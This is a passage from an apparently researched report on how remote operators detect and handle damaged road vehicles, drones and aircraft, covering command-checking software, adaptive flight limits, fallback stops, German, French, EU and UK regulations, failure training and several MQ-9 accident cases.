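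People called for help more often without the amber border, both when the situation was meant to prompt a call and when it was not. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems without it. The border seems to have reassured people that the car had detected the situation. It prevented unnecessary calls but also some that might have been needed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers removed the border only from the last event in a car's video, after participants had been watching for some time.

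The text message influenced participants most. When the car requested help, participants called for help 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the car alone 94% of the time. None of the messages concerned the brakes or steering, but people might trust messages about them just as readily. If a car failed to detect that its brakes were weak, its display would probably look normal, and most operators would have little reason to question it.

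A display can reduce this risk by showing the command and the measured result side by side. If the operator requests braking of 4 m/s² and the car slows at only 2 m/s², the operator can see the difference even if the car's software has not diagnosed a fault. The operator would still have to work out whether the cause was the brakes or a slippery road. The display also would not reveal a steering limit until the operator requested a sharper turn than the car could make.

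## Vehicles that check or limit the operator's commands

A display prevents an accident only if the operator looks at it, believes it and changes the command. Software on the vehicle can also compare the command with what the vehicle can still do, and intervene before anything moves. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in cockpit simulators, computer models and a prototype interface for undamaged cars, but they don't seem to have tested it with remote operators of damaged vehicles.

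### Checking a path before driving it

Consider again the example car whose front wheels can turn only 10°, and the operator who draws a path with a 12-metre radius around a broken-down lorry. Suppose that this time the software has diagnosed the fault. A check could work like this:

1. Calculate what the path requires. Here it is 13.6° of steering at 3 m/s, plus enough braking to stop at the end.
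2. Take the car's current limits and subtract a safety margin. With a margin of 1°, the car may use 9° of steering.
3. Simulate the drive with a model of the damaged car, checking that it stays clear of obstacles and could stop safely from every point on the path.
4. Accept, slow, reshape or reject the command.
5. Show the operator the result and the reason for it.

The car can't follow the drawn path because the path needs a wheel angle of 13.6° and the car may use only 9°. Driving more slowly wouldn't help, since at low speed the turning radius depends on the wheel angle. The software could widen the curve to a radius of 18.3 metres, but the car would then have to start turning 2.4 metres earlier than the operator intended.

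| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The path is within the limits, including the margin | A curve with a 20-metre radius, which needs about 8° of steering |
| Slow | The path is safe at a lower speed | A car that can brake at only 2 m/s² and must be able to stop within 3 metres drives at 3.5 m/s instead of 5 |
| Reshape | A similar path is safe | The car starts its turn 2.4 metres earlier |
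| Reject | There is no safe path nearby | The lorry is too close for the wider curve |

Explaining a correction to the operator matters most when the software changes the vehicle's path. If the car gets round a lorry and the operator receives no message, they may conclude that the steering is fine and later send the car into a narrow street. A message such as "curve widened: steering limited to 10°" would correct that belief.

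Simulating the drive is harder when the vehicle is close to losing grip, and software could then use a learned predictor like the one Schubert and colleagues trained.

The check can also continue while the car is moving, which helps if the software has missed the fault and accepted the 12-metre curve. A steering sensor can detect that the wheels have stopped at 10° when they should be at 13.6°. If the car starts braking half a second later, at 4 m/s², it stops within about 2.6 metres of the detection. In the earlier version, the car travelled 10 metres before the operator noticed the error on video, and another 5 before it stopped.

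### Offering only manoeuvres that are possible

Software can also run the check first and offer the operator only the manoeuvres that pass, so the operator can't draw a curve that the vehicle is unable to follow.

*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) describes a tablet interface that lets a remote operator choose a command and leaves the steering and braking to the car. When the car stops, the software identifies the reason and lists suitable commands, such as "Bypass from Left" for a fallen tree. Fourteen people clicked through a prototype with 175 screens during video calls of about 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, and two had helped develop teleoperation systems. They had to deal with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

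Thirteen of the 14 considered such commands a realistic and desirable way to control a car, although four of the 13 added that it depended on the situation. One of them guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. Several wanted the "Progress Slowly" command to be clearer, and one asked whether the car would "move a fixed distance and stop". That question would matter more after a failure, because a car with weak brakes might not stop where a car with normal brakes would.

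Tener and Lanir argue that standard commands let operators switch between types of vehicle without forming a new mental model of each. This would help with Hoffmann and Diermeyer's problem CF-6, in which an operator carries over beliefs from one vehicle to another. After a failure, however, standard commands help only if the software removes those the car can no longer carry out. Removing them without explanation could cause a new mistake, since an operator who no longer sees "Bypass from Left" may think the car can't turn left at all. It would be better to grey out the command and give the reason.

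The prototype included no vehicle faults, and Tener and Lanir did not compare it with another interface. Their study is good evidence that experienced operators find the approach acceptable, but it doesn't show that the approach prevents mistakes about a damaged car. Tener and Lanir expect the operator to call a field team for a problem such as a flat tyre.

### Flight limits that adapt to damage

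Airliners with electronic flight controls already limit what pilots can command. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the software won't let the aircraft bank beyond 67°, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing prefers soft limits, which pilots can exceed by pushing harder on the controls. These limits don't account for ice or damage, so a pilot can stall an iced aircraft without reaching them.

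In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (2017), Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues tested flight limits that change with the aircraft's condition. Their software uses updated estimates of lift and drag to recalculate the lowest safe speed, the steepest safe bank and the hardest safe pull-up. It then removes any part of the pilot's command that would exceed these limits. The main display shows the limits, and as the aircraft approaches a stall, the control stick stiffens and finally shakes.

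Seven airline pilots flew two difficult approaches in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology, with both conventional and adaptive protection. On the approach to Amsterdam, ice gradually built up on the wings. With the adaptive system, the pilots stayed significantly further from the stall angle, the lowest safe speed and the steepest safe bank.

Lombaerts and colleagues describe one pilot's flights. With conventional protection, ice reduced the steepest safe bank by more than 10° without the pilot realising it, and the aircraft briefly exceeded its true stall angle. With the adaptive system, the same pilot flew faster, and banked more steeply in the turn while staying at least as far from the limit as before. Accurate limits can therefore correct a pilot who underestimates what the aircraft can do, as well as one who overestimates it.

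On an approach to Nice, the aircraft met windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The adaptive system made no measurable difference because the pilots followed the recovery procedure they had practised in training. New information may have little effect on operators who already have a fixed response to an emergency.

The pilots used the new display, stick and limits together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Seven pilots are also too few for firm conclusions. The bank limiter always allowed 30° of bank, even if ice meant that this would stall the aircraft. The pilots said they were seldom confused about what the protection was doing, with an average rating of 8.1 on a scale where 10 meant never. A remote pilot, who can't feel the aircraft move, might be confused more often, and would feel the stick stiffen only if the ground station had a stick that could do this.

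### Controllers that restore familiar handling

Some controllers go further and make a damaged aircraft respond much as it did before the damage. Smaili, Breeman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation for Loss-of-Control Recovery and Prevention*, tested such a controller on a computer model of El Al flight 1862. The aircraft, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines on its right wing on 4 October 1992 and crashed into an apartment building near Amsterdam.

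Even with the flight data and years to study it, experts disagreed about what the aircraft could still do. Official investigators concluded that a successful landing was highly improbable. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre later found that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with unconventional techniques. At its actual weight of about 317 tonnes, it could just fly straight and level, using more than the maximum continuous thrust of its two remaining engines. Dumping fuel to bring it down to 262 tonnes would have improved its climb and control. The crew had no training for such a failure and no calculation of the aircraft's new limits.

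The new controller estimates the damaged aircraft's aerodynamics in flight. It then works out which combination of the remaining control surfaces will produce the motion the pilot requested. Each step took 2.6 milliseconds on a desktop computer, compared with 0.02 milliseconds for the original control system. Smaili and colleagues thought this was probably still too demanding for aircraft computers at the time.

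Six airline pilots, averaging about 14,000 flight hours, took part in the simulator tests. Five of them, all qualified to fly the Boeing 747, rated the aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as level 1, 4 to 6 as level 2, and 7 to 9 as level 3.

| Condition | Ordinary controls | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Level 1 from most pilots | Level 1 from most pilots |
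| Both right-wing engines lost | Level 2 | About level 1 |
| Rudder stuck fully to the left | Mostly level 2, but level 3 in some turning tasks | About level 2 |

With the rudder stuck, the new controller stopped the aircraft from rotating but didn't return it to its original attitude. The aircraft flew on with a constant roll or sideslip that the pilot hadn't commanded. The pilots found this disturbing, which probably explains the lower ratings.

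The researchers told the pilots about each failure before they flew. The results therefore show how well pilots could fly an aircraft with known damage, not whether they would have judged unfamiliar damage correctly. The rated approaches ended at 500 feet (150 metres), so the evidence that the pilots could have landed is indirect.

Smaili and colleagues write that, ideally, pilots wouldn't notice any difference in handling between the damaged and undamaged aircraft. But this can hide how much the safe envelope has shrunk. In some tests the control surfaces reached the end of their travel, which can cause what the researchers call a "clifflike deterioration" and possibly a loss of control. They recommend that controllers that compensate for damage always include information about the safe envelope.

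### When stopping depends on the broken part

If software rejects a command or the link fails, a road vehicle will usually stop. In 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using an onboard system built for that purpose. In their example, neither the automated driving software nor this fallback system can handle snow. The authorities might therefore permit the car on a Berlin highway in summer but not in winter, even if a remote operator could drive it through snow.

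They concede that the fallback system would itself be a form of Level 4 automation, which drives without a human ready to take over. Companies often use teleoperation to avoid some of the difficulty of building such automation, but the fallback system would only have to bring the car to a suitable stop.

Simply braking in a straight line would be much easier to build. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated what would happen if a remotely driven car did this after losing its connection. They took the speeds and gaps of cars following each other from drone recordings of a straight city street, which gave them about 186,000 starting situations. In each one, the front car began to brake at once and the driver behind braked at up to 3.41 m/s² after a delay. These are the shares that ended in a collision, with ranges covering two models of the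 driver behind:

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because many of the starting situations came from the same pair of cars a moment apart, and the researchers did not model how often connections fail or how often another car is close behind. They also did not simulate steering, or automatic emergency braking in the car behind. The simulation is still good evidence that designers can't assume an immediate stop is safe.

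Both studies concern lost connections, but a failed brake or steering motor could also disable the fallback. From 50 km/h, the example car needs 28 metres to stop at 3.41 m/s². If a failure reduced its maximum braking from 8 to 4 m/s², it could still stop in that distance. If it could manage only 1.71 m/s², it would need 57 metres. It would then be less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something in front.

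A steering failure can be worse, because a car can't stop in a straight line if its wheels are stuck at an angle. If the front wheels are stuck at 5° and the car brakes from 30 km/h at 3.41 m/s², it moves about 1.6 metres sideways before it stops, enough to leave most lanes. If its brakes are also weak and it slows at only 1.71 m/s², it moves about 6 metres sideways.

A separate fallback computer doesn't solve this problem if it has to use the same brakes and steering. The software should therefore recalculate the fallback after each fault and reject commands that would take the car somewhere it could no longer stop safely. Some researchers have proposed that the operator keep a "free corridor" ahead of the car, long enough to stop in if the link fails. After a brake failure the corridor would have to be longer, and on a crowded street the operator might not be able to keep it clear.

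### German and European rules

German law calls the remote operator of an autonomous vehicle the technical supervisor. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, divides responsibility between the vehicle and this person:

| Situation | What the vehicle must do | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|---|
| One of its functions is impaired | Report this to the supervisor immediately | Assess the vehicle's status signals and take any necessary safety measures |
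| It can't continue without breaking a traffic rule | Enter a minimal risk condition, propose possible manoeuvres and supply data for judging them | Assess a proposed manoeuvre and release the vehicle to perform it if this is safe |
| The supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people | Refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition | |
| The radio link fails | Enter a minimal risk condition | |

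In the parliamentary paper from the Bundesrat (2021), the supervisor's duty is to assess ("bewerten") a proposed manoeuvre, so clicking to approve it isn't enough. The supervisor can assess it properly only if the vehicle's data include its current limits.

The Act requires equipment capable of "automatically setting the motor vehicle in a state that minimizes risk" (Brettin and colleagues' translation) if a malfunction impairs autonomous driving or the vehicle reaches the limits of its operating area. Brettin and colleagues think this wording suggests that the vehicle should stop, which leaves it unclear when it may ask for help and carry on.

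The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), an ordinance that Germany last amended in May 2026, sets more detailed rules. The vehicle's keeper must prove that autonomous driving can be deactivated and manoeuvres released "zu jeder Zeit" (at all times) throughout the operating area. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle will still meet the technical requirements despite "Alterung und Abnutzung" (ageing and wear) of the relevant components, which at least in principle covers brakes that gradually weaken. The authorities may approve an operating area only if the vehicle can handle the driving there independently, so a company can't rely on supervisors to make up for software unsuited to the area.

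Germany has had a separate ordinance for remotely driven vehicles since 2025. It requires a minimal risk manoeuvre distinct from automatic emergency braking. However, according to the 2025 study by Brettin and colleagues, it doesn't specify what the manoeuvre must be able to achieve. A manufacturer could therefore comply without showing that the manoeuvre still works after a brake or steering failure, unless the approval authority asked it to.

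The EU's type-approval rules for automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, allow a "remote intervention operator" to help a fully automated vehicle but not to drive it. They define a minimal risk manoeuvre as one "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". A 2026 overview by the research service of the Bundestag similarly describes Level 4 vehicles as able to put themselves into a "safe state" if necessary. Brettin and colleagues, however, avoid calling the stopped condition safe. A car with stuck steering may not be able to control where it stops.

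### Refusals, overrides and trust

A check based on a wrong diagnosis can approve dangerous commands. If the software has missed the steering fault, it will accept the 12-metre curve the operator drew. The German requirement that vehicles refuse dangerous manoeuvres has the same weakness, because a vehicle can't detect that a curve is dangerous if its own data show that the steering is working normally.

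Designers can allow for uncertainty by adding a safety margin, but this rules out some safe commands. Lombaerts and colleagues calculated the effect for their airliner at 83 m/s and an altitude of 4,000 metres:

| Allowance for error in the wing's greatest lift | Lowest permitted speed | Steepest permitted bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 m/s | 53° |
| 5% | 65.6 m/s | 51° |
| 10% | 67.4 m/s | 49° |
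| 15% | 69.3 m/s | 46° |

Even the largest allowance leaves more than the 35° that airliners normally use. For a vehicle closer to its limits, a similar allowance could rule out the only way to safety.

Operators who often see the check refuse safe commands may also start to ignore it and override its refusals. Suppose operators send 1,000 commands to damaged cars, and the cars cannot safely carry out 20 of those commands. If the check refuses 19 of the 20 but also wrongly refuses 10% of the other 980, then 98 of its 117 refusals (84%) are mistaken.

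There is disagreement over whether operators should be able to override the check. If a fault keeps the wheels from turning further than 10°, an override can't change that, so it is useful only when the software's limits are wrong or include a safety margin. For example, a car might stop on a level crossing and refuse to move because its software has detected a possible brake fault. If a train is coming, creeping forward with doubtful brakes is safer than staying put. A hard limit would prevent the operator from moving the car, while a soft limit would allow it after a deliberate confirmation. Brettin and colleagues suggest that driving outside the permitted conditions might be justifiable in emergencies, such as when a passenger is in imminent danger.

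When a vehicle rejects a command, the operator who most wants to override it may be the one who is mistaken about what the vehicle can still do. In the 2023 MQ-9 accident, for instance, the supervisor was confident enough to have the pilot reset the generator when the procedure did not call for it. A reasonable compromise would be to let operators use up the safety margin at very low speed, but not exceed a limit the vehicle has measured directly.

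Operators may also come to rely on the check and stop thinking about the vehicle's condition. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, but the amber border in Bogg and Birrell's study may have had a similar effect. Suppose operators notice half of all impossible commands and the check catches 90%. If their misses are independent, 5% of impossible commands get through. If operators stop looking, 10% get through, still far fewer than the 50% that would without a check. When a fault goes undetected, their misses are not independent, because the operator's display and the check rely on the same diagnosis.

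## Training, checklists and teamwork

When neither the display nor the automatic checks show a fault, the operator must notice it from how the vehicle moves. Training could prepare operators for this, and colleagues could catch what they miss. The best evidence comes from pilots aboard aircraft. No published trial seems to have measured whether practice with damaged vehicles helps drone crews, remote drivers, railway controllers or ships' positioning operators.

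### What operators have to learn

When a remotely driven car pulls to the right, an operator who understands its systems can tell that a failed front left brake would cause this only during braking, while a bent or stuck steering part would cause it all the time. A practised response lets the operator slow down and stop before working out the cause. Neither the knowledge nor the practised response helps much if the operator has already blamed the steering and stopped looking for other causes, so operators also need the habit of checking their first diagnosis. Here they could let the car roll a few metres without braking. If it runs straight, the steering is probably fine.

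Lessons can teach the knowledge, and repetition the response. The habit probably needs exercises in which the obvious diagnosis is sometimes wrong.

Operators also have to learn how to test a vehicle before relying on it. A useful test requires as much of the vehicle as the next manoeuvre will, but is done where a poor result does no harm. Before sending the example car round the 12-metre curve, which needs 13.6° of steering, the operator could try turning the wheels to 15° while the car stands still. The steering reading would stop at 10°, revealing a limit that a test at 5° would miss.

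Brakes need similar care, because a gentle stop looks normal even when they are weak. With the brakes at half strength, a hard stop from 10 km/h takes about a metre instead of half a metre, and the difference is hard to see on video. The operator should compare the requested deceleration with the measured one, and repeat the test if the fault could be getting worse.

Some tests use up the vehicle's remaining resources. The MQ-9 pilot in December 2014 had to consider that lowering the landing gear might drain the batteries. A sensible rule is to stop and ask for help when the vehicle's response differs from the command for no clear reason, or when the next manoeuvre demands more of the vehicle than anyone has tested. Crews of aircraft and ships also need to know how long they can safely wait for an answer.

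### Practising failures

Pilots can learn a response so narrowly that it works only in the form they practised. In a Boeing 747 simulator, eighteen working 747 pilots faced emergencies they had trained for. They responded well to the familiar versions, but less reliably when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested varied, unpredictable practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, trained for about half an hour in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Both groups had the same number of engine and rudder failures. One group knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times. The other group faced the failures in mixed order, on different sides and in different winds, and learned what had failed only after their first attempt at each.

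In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land. Below about 80 knots (150 km/h), the remaining controls couldn't counter the uneven thrust, so adding power on the good engine made the aircraft roll out of control. A pilot could land by keeping the speed up or by descending steeply with little power.

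| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |

The two groups took about equally long to name the engine failure, but the pilots with varied practice better understood what the failure meant for the landing. A remote operator has to judge the same thing after reading a fault message.

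Both groups also faced a false airspeed reading, a problem unrelated to their practice, and their results did not differ significantly. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots about engine and rudder failures without making them better at diagnosing surprises in general, though a study with ten pilots per group could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tests came right after the practice, so they don't show how much the pilots would have remembered months later.

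In *Upset Simulation and Training Initiatives for U.S. Navy Commercial Derived Aircraft*, Donaldson, Priest and colleagues describe a trial in which 30 US Navy pilots attempted recoveries in a real Learjet, whose computers could make it handle like a larger aircraft with failed controls. Ten pilots then trained in a ground simulator, ten trained in the Learjet, and ten flew ordinary instrument manoeuvres. All 30 attempted the recoveries again immediately afterwards.

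Some tests began with a working aircraft at an extreme angle. In others, a failure such as a runaway trim system meant that the pilot had to find a new way to control the aircraft. For the tests in which the nose was too low or the trim ran away, instructors' grades showed this pattern:

| Training | Working aircraft, extreme angle | Runaway trim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, all groups | Marginal | Unsatisfactory |
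| After the ground simulator | Satisfactory | Still short of satisfactory |
| After the Learjet | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| After ordinary flying | Hardly changed | Still short of satisfactory |

Donaldson and colleagues conclude that simulator training helps but isn't enough by itself, because a simulator can't reproduce the forces pilots feel in flight. Their explanation is plausible, but the Learjet group also had the advantage of being tested in the same aircraft it trained in.

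The missing forces should matter less for remote operators, who don't feel them at work either. A simulator can reproduce a remote operator's desk almost exactly, but the damaged vehicle is harder to reproduce. When Donaldson and colleagues compared a NASA simulator with flight data from the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft, they found that the real aircraft pitched up more abruptly near the stall than the simulated one. Similarly, a driving simulator whose weak brakes behave too predictably could teach operators a rule that fails on the road.

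Trainers could instead use software to limit the steering or brakes of a healthy car on a closed track, with a safety driver aboard who can restore them at once. The Learjet worked in much the same way. Instructors could set the strength of a fault from 0 to 10, and a button returned the aircraft to level flight. Most exercises began at 15,000 feet (4,600 metres), and the simulated stalls took place well above the Learjet's own stall speed.

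One pilot said it helped to see milder versions of a fault first. Several wanted to continue the simulator exercises to a landing. Remote operators would probably benefit from this too, since they have to decide where to send a damaged vehicle as well as regain control of it.

Ship crews can practise thruster failures in simulators and discuss drills published by IMCA, but the existence of a drill is little evidence of what crews later do at sea. Railway controllers could practise finding a route for a train that has lost a third of its brakes, using its new stopping distance on each gradient. In the exercise, the driver could give them misleading information, as the driver in Tasmania might have done after trusting the brake-pressure reading. The closest evidence for remote road driving comes from Vay, where safety drivers intervened much less often as the remote drivers gained experience,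 although the cars were working normally.

Neither pilot experiment followed its participants back to work, which would be difficult because serious failures are rare. Suppose that operators give a dangerous command after 10% of failures, and that training halves this to 5%. Researchers would need to observe about 870 failures, half of them with trained operators, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company with 50 such failures a year would need more than 17 years. Unannounced simulator tests several months after training would be quicker, but they would measure how much operators remember rather than how they behave in service.

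### A practice emergency that destroyed a drone

On 20 February 2016, an MQ-9 crew returning to Kandahar, Afghanistan, practised an approach as if the engine had failed. In this exercise, the pilot reduces power, glides towards the runway, then restores power and flies over it without landing.

According to Air Force Times, the pilot set the power below the recommended level, and the aircraft descended too steeply. The pilot noticed it was slow, and the sensor operator said it was low. The runway was visible on the pilot's screen, but the pilot couldn't find it and asked the sensor operator where it was. The sensor operator replied, "It's way out in front of you."

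The pilot then abandoned the approach and tried to add power. By then the aircraft was 17 knots (31 km/h) below its approach speed and descending at 880 feet (270 metres) a minute. It crashed about 900 feet short of the runway, at a cost of $12.3 million.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft was in a "low energy state", meaning it had little speed or height to spare. The exercise had created a real emergency in an aircraft with no mechanical fault, because the pilot could not restore the engine's power quickly enough to make up for the height and speed already lost.

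The pilot had 373 flight hours on the MQ-9 but had flown only twice in the previous 30 days. This met the Air Force's minimum, and the pilot thought it was enough to stay proficient, but the squadron commander disagreed. Investigators listed overconfidence as a contributing factor in the crash. The case shows that a pilot can meet the minimum number of flights and still not be ready for an emergency exercise, though one crash can't show how quickly flying skills fade.

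The pilot's decision to abandon the approach relied largely on an "internal clock" and on not seeing the runway where expected. The crew could have agreed beforehand on a minimum height at each point of the approach, below which the pilot would add power immediately. The sensor operator's warning would then have been a reason to stop the exercise rather than more information to consider. Crews could also practise most of the glide towards an imaginary runway several thousand feet up, and the last part in a simulator.

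### Checklists, handovers and second opinions

A checklist can correct a wrong belief if it makes the operator look for evidence against it. In the Seychelles, an instruction to check the landing gear with the camera could have done this. But a checklist works only if the crew uses it, and the pilot at Nogales did not.

Checklists are less helpful when the operator has chosen the wrong one. A checklist for steering faults may not mention the brakes, so its first step should test whether the steering is at fault. Researchers have tried a short script with airline pilots for situations in which nobody yet knows what has failed. The pilots calm down, call out the basic flight readings, suggest an explanation, then make and carry out a plan. Calling out the readings first may stop a crew from settling on a cause too soon. If the aircraft is about to stall, however, the crew has to respond immediately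 and leave the script until afterwards.

Handovers need a script because the new operator doesn't know what to ask. For the example car, a useful message would cover what the car can do and what nobody has checked: "The wheels stop at 10° both ways, measured at 14:05 while stationary. Brakes normal from 20 km/h, untested at higher speeds. Cause unknown." The new operator should repeat the message back before taking control.

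A handover script should also cover the equipment at both ends. A question about the software version might have saved the MQ-9 lost in December 2014, and a question about throttle calibration might have saved the one lost in November 2015. Questions like these can be added after an accident, but a script that covers everything may be too long to use when a battery is running out, so questions about problems that can make control impossible should come first.

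A second person helps most if they reach their own conclusion. Asking a colleague "What do you see when I brake?" makes this easier than asking "Why is the steering pulling right?", which tells them where to look. The newcomers in the Seychelles and at Nogales reached their own conclusions, but too late. It would be better to bring in someone new earlier and give them a few seconds to read the screen before they hear the crew's explanation.

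Adding people doesn't help if they all get their information from one confident supervisor, as happened before the September 2023 MQ-9 loss. A supervisor can reduce this risk by reporting readings separately from conclusions and by letting the other teams see the aircraft's data themselves. The sensor operator or a junior colleague should also be able to call for a pause without proving what is wrong.

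### What the rules require

Germany, France and the United Kingdom all expect remote operators to have training, but their rules cover different kinds of work:

| | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Remote driving | Remote assistance to automated passenger transport | Remote assistance and remote driving |
| Status | Binding | Binding | Voluntary guide |
| Training | Eleven topics, with no minimum duration | At least four days | Guidance on selecting and training operators |
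| Practice with failed vehicles | Not required | Exercises must include technical malfunctions, but not specifically damaged vehicles | Not a legal requirement under the guide |
| Keeping skills up | Regular checks, and further training after changes | Regular refresher training | Guidance on assessing and maintaining competence |

Germany's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025, requires remote drivers to be at least 21 and to have held the right driving licence for three years. Their training has to cover network delay and how to compensate for it, video faults, and safety checks before, during and after a trip. The company must check drivers' competence regularly, on real trips or in a simulator.

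The ordinance requires the vehicle to detect any failure of a system it needs for driving and bring itself to a safe stop. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause. Practice with failed vehicles can still be useful, because drivers have to cope with the seconds before the car stops and with faults that the car doesn't detect. The required safety checks could include brake and steering tests, but the ordinance doesn't specify how demanding they should be.

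According to the French Ministry for Ecology's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022), remote operators in France must learn what the vehicles can do and the limits of the technical system. They must also practise situations such as a malfunction of that system. This comes closest to requiring practice with failed vehicles, but the "technical system" also includes the control centre and roadside equipment. A company might therefore meet the requirement with a failed camera or computer and never show operators a vehicle with weak brakes.

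French rules also separate the operator's job from that of a supervisor, who checks that operators follow procedures (French Ministry for Transportation, *Automated road transport systems*, 2024). The supervisor could offer a useful second opinion, provided they do more than confirm the operator's diagnosis. The same document summarises EU approval rules that require manufacturers to give remote operators instructions for failures and to specify a warning signal for each failure condition. Operators can learn what a warning means from written instructions, but the instructions don't give them practice in responding to it.

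In Britain, the national standards body, BSI, published the guide *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* in 2025. It covers the competence of whole teams as well as individual operators, which matters for handovers. Coventry University says its researchers, including those who ran the alert experiment with amber borders, used industry feedback to create the guide.

Regulators have had little research on remote operators to work from. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues listed the competence and fitness of remote operators among the subjects that still needed study. Germany's ordinance may produce some of the missing evidence, because each company must commission independent research on how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers. The final reports are due three years after a vehicle's registration, so the first should appear around the end of 2028. The ordinance doesn't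 require this research to include tests of drivers on damaged vehicles.
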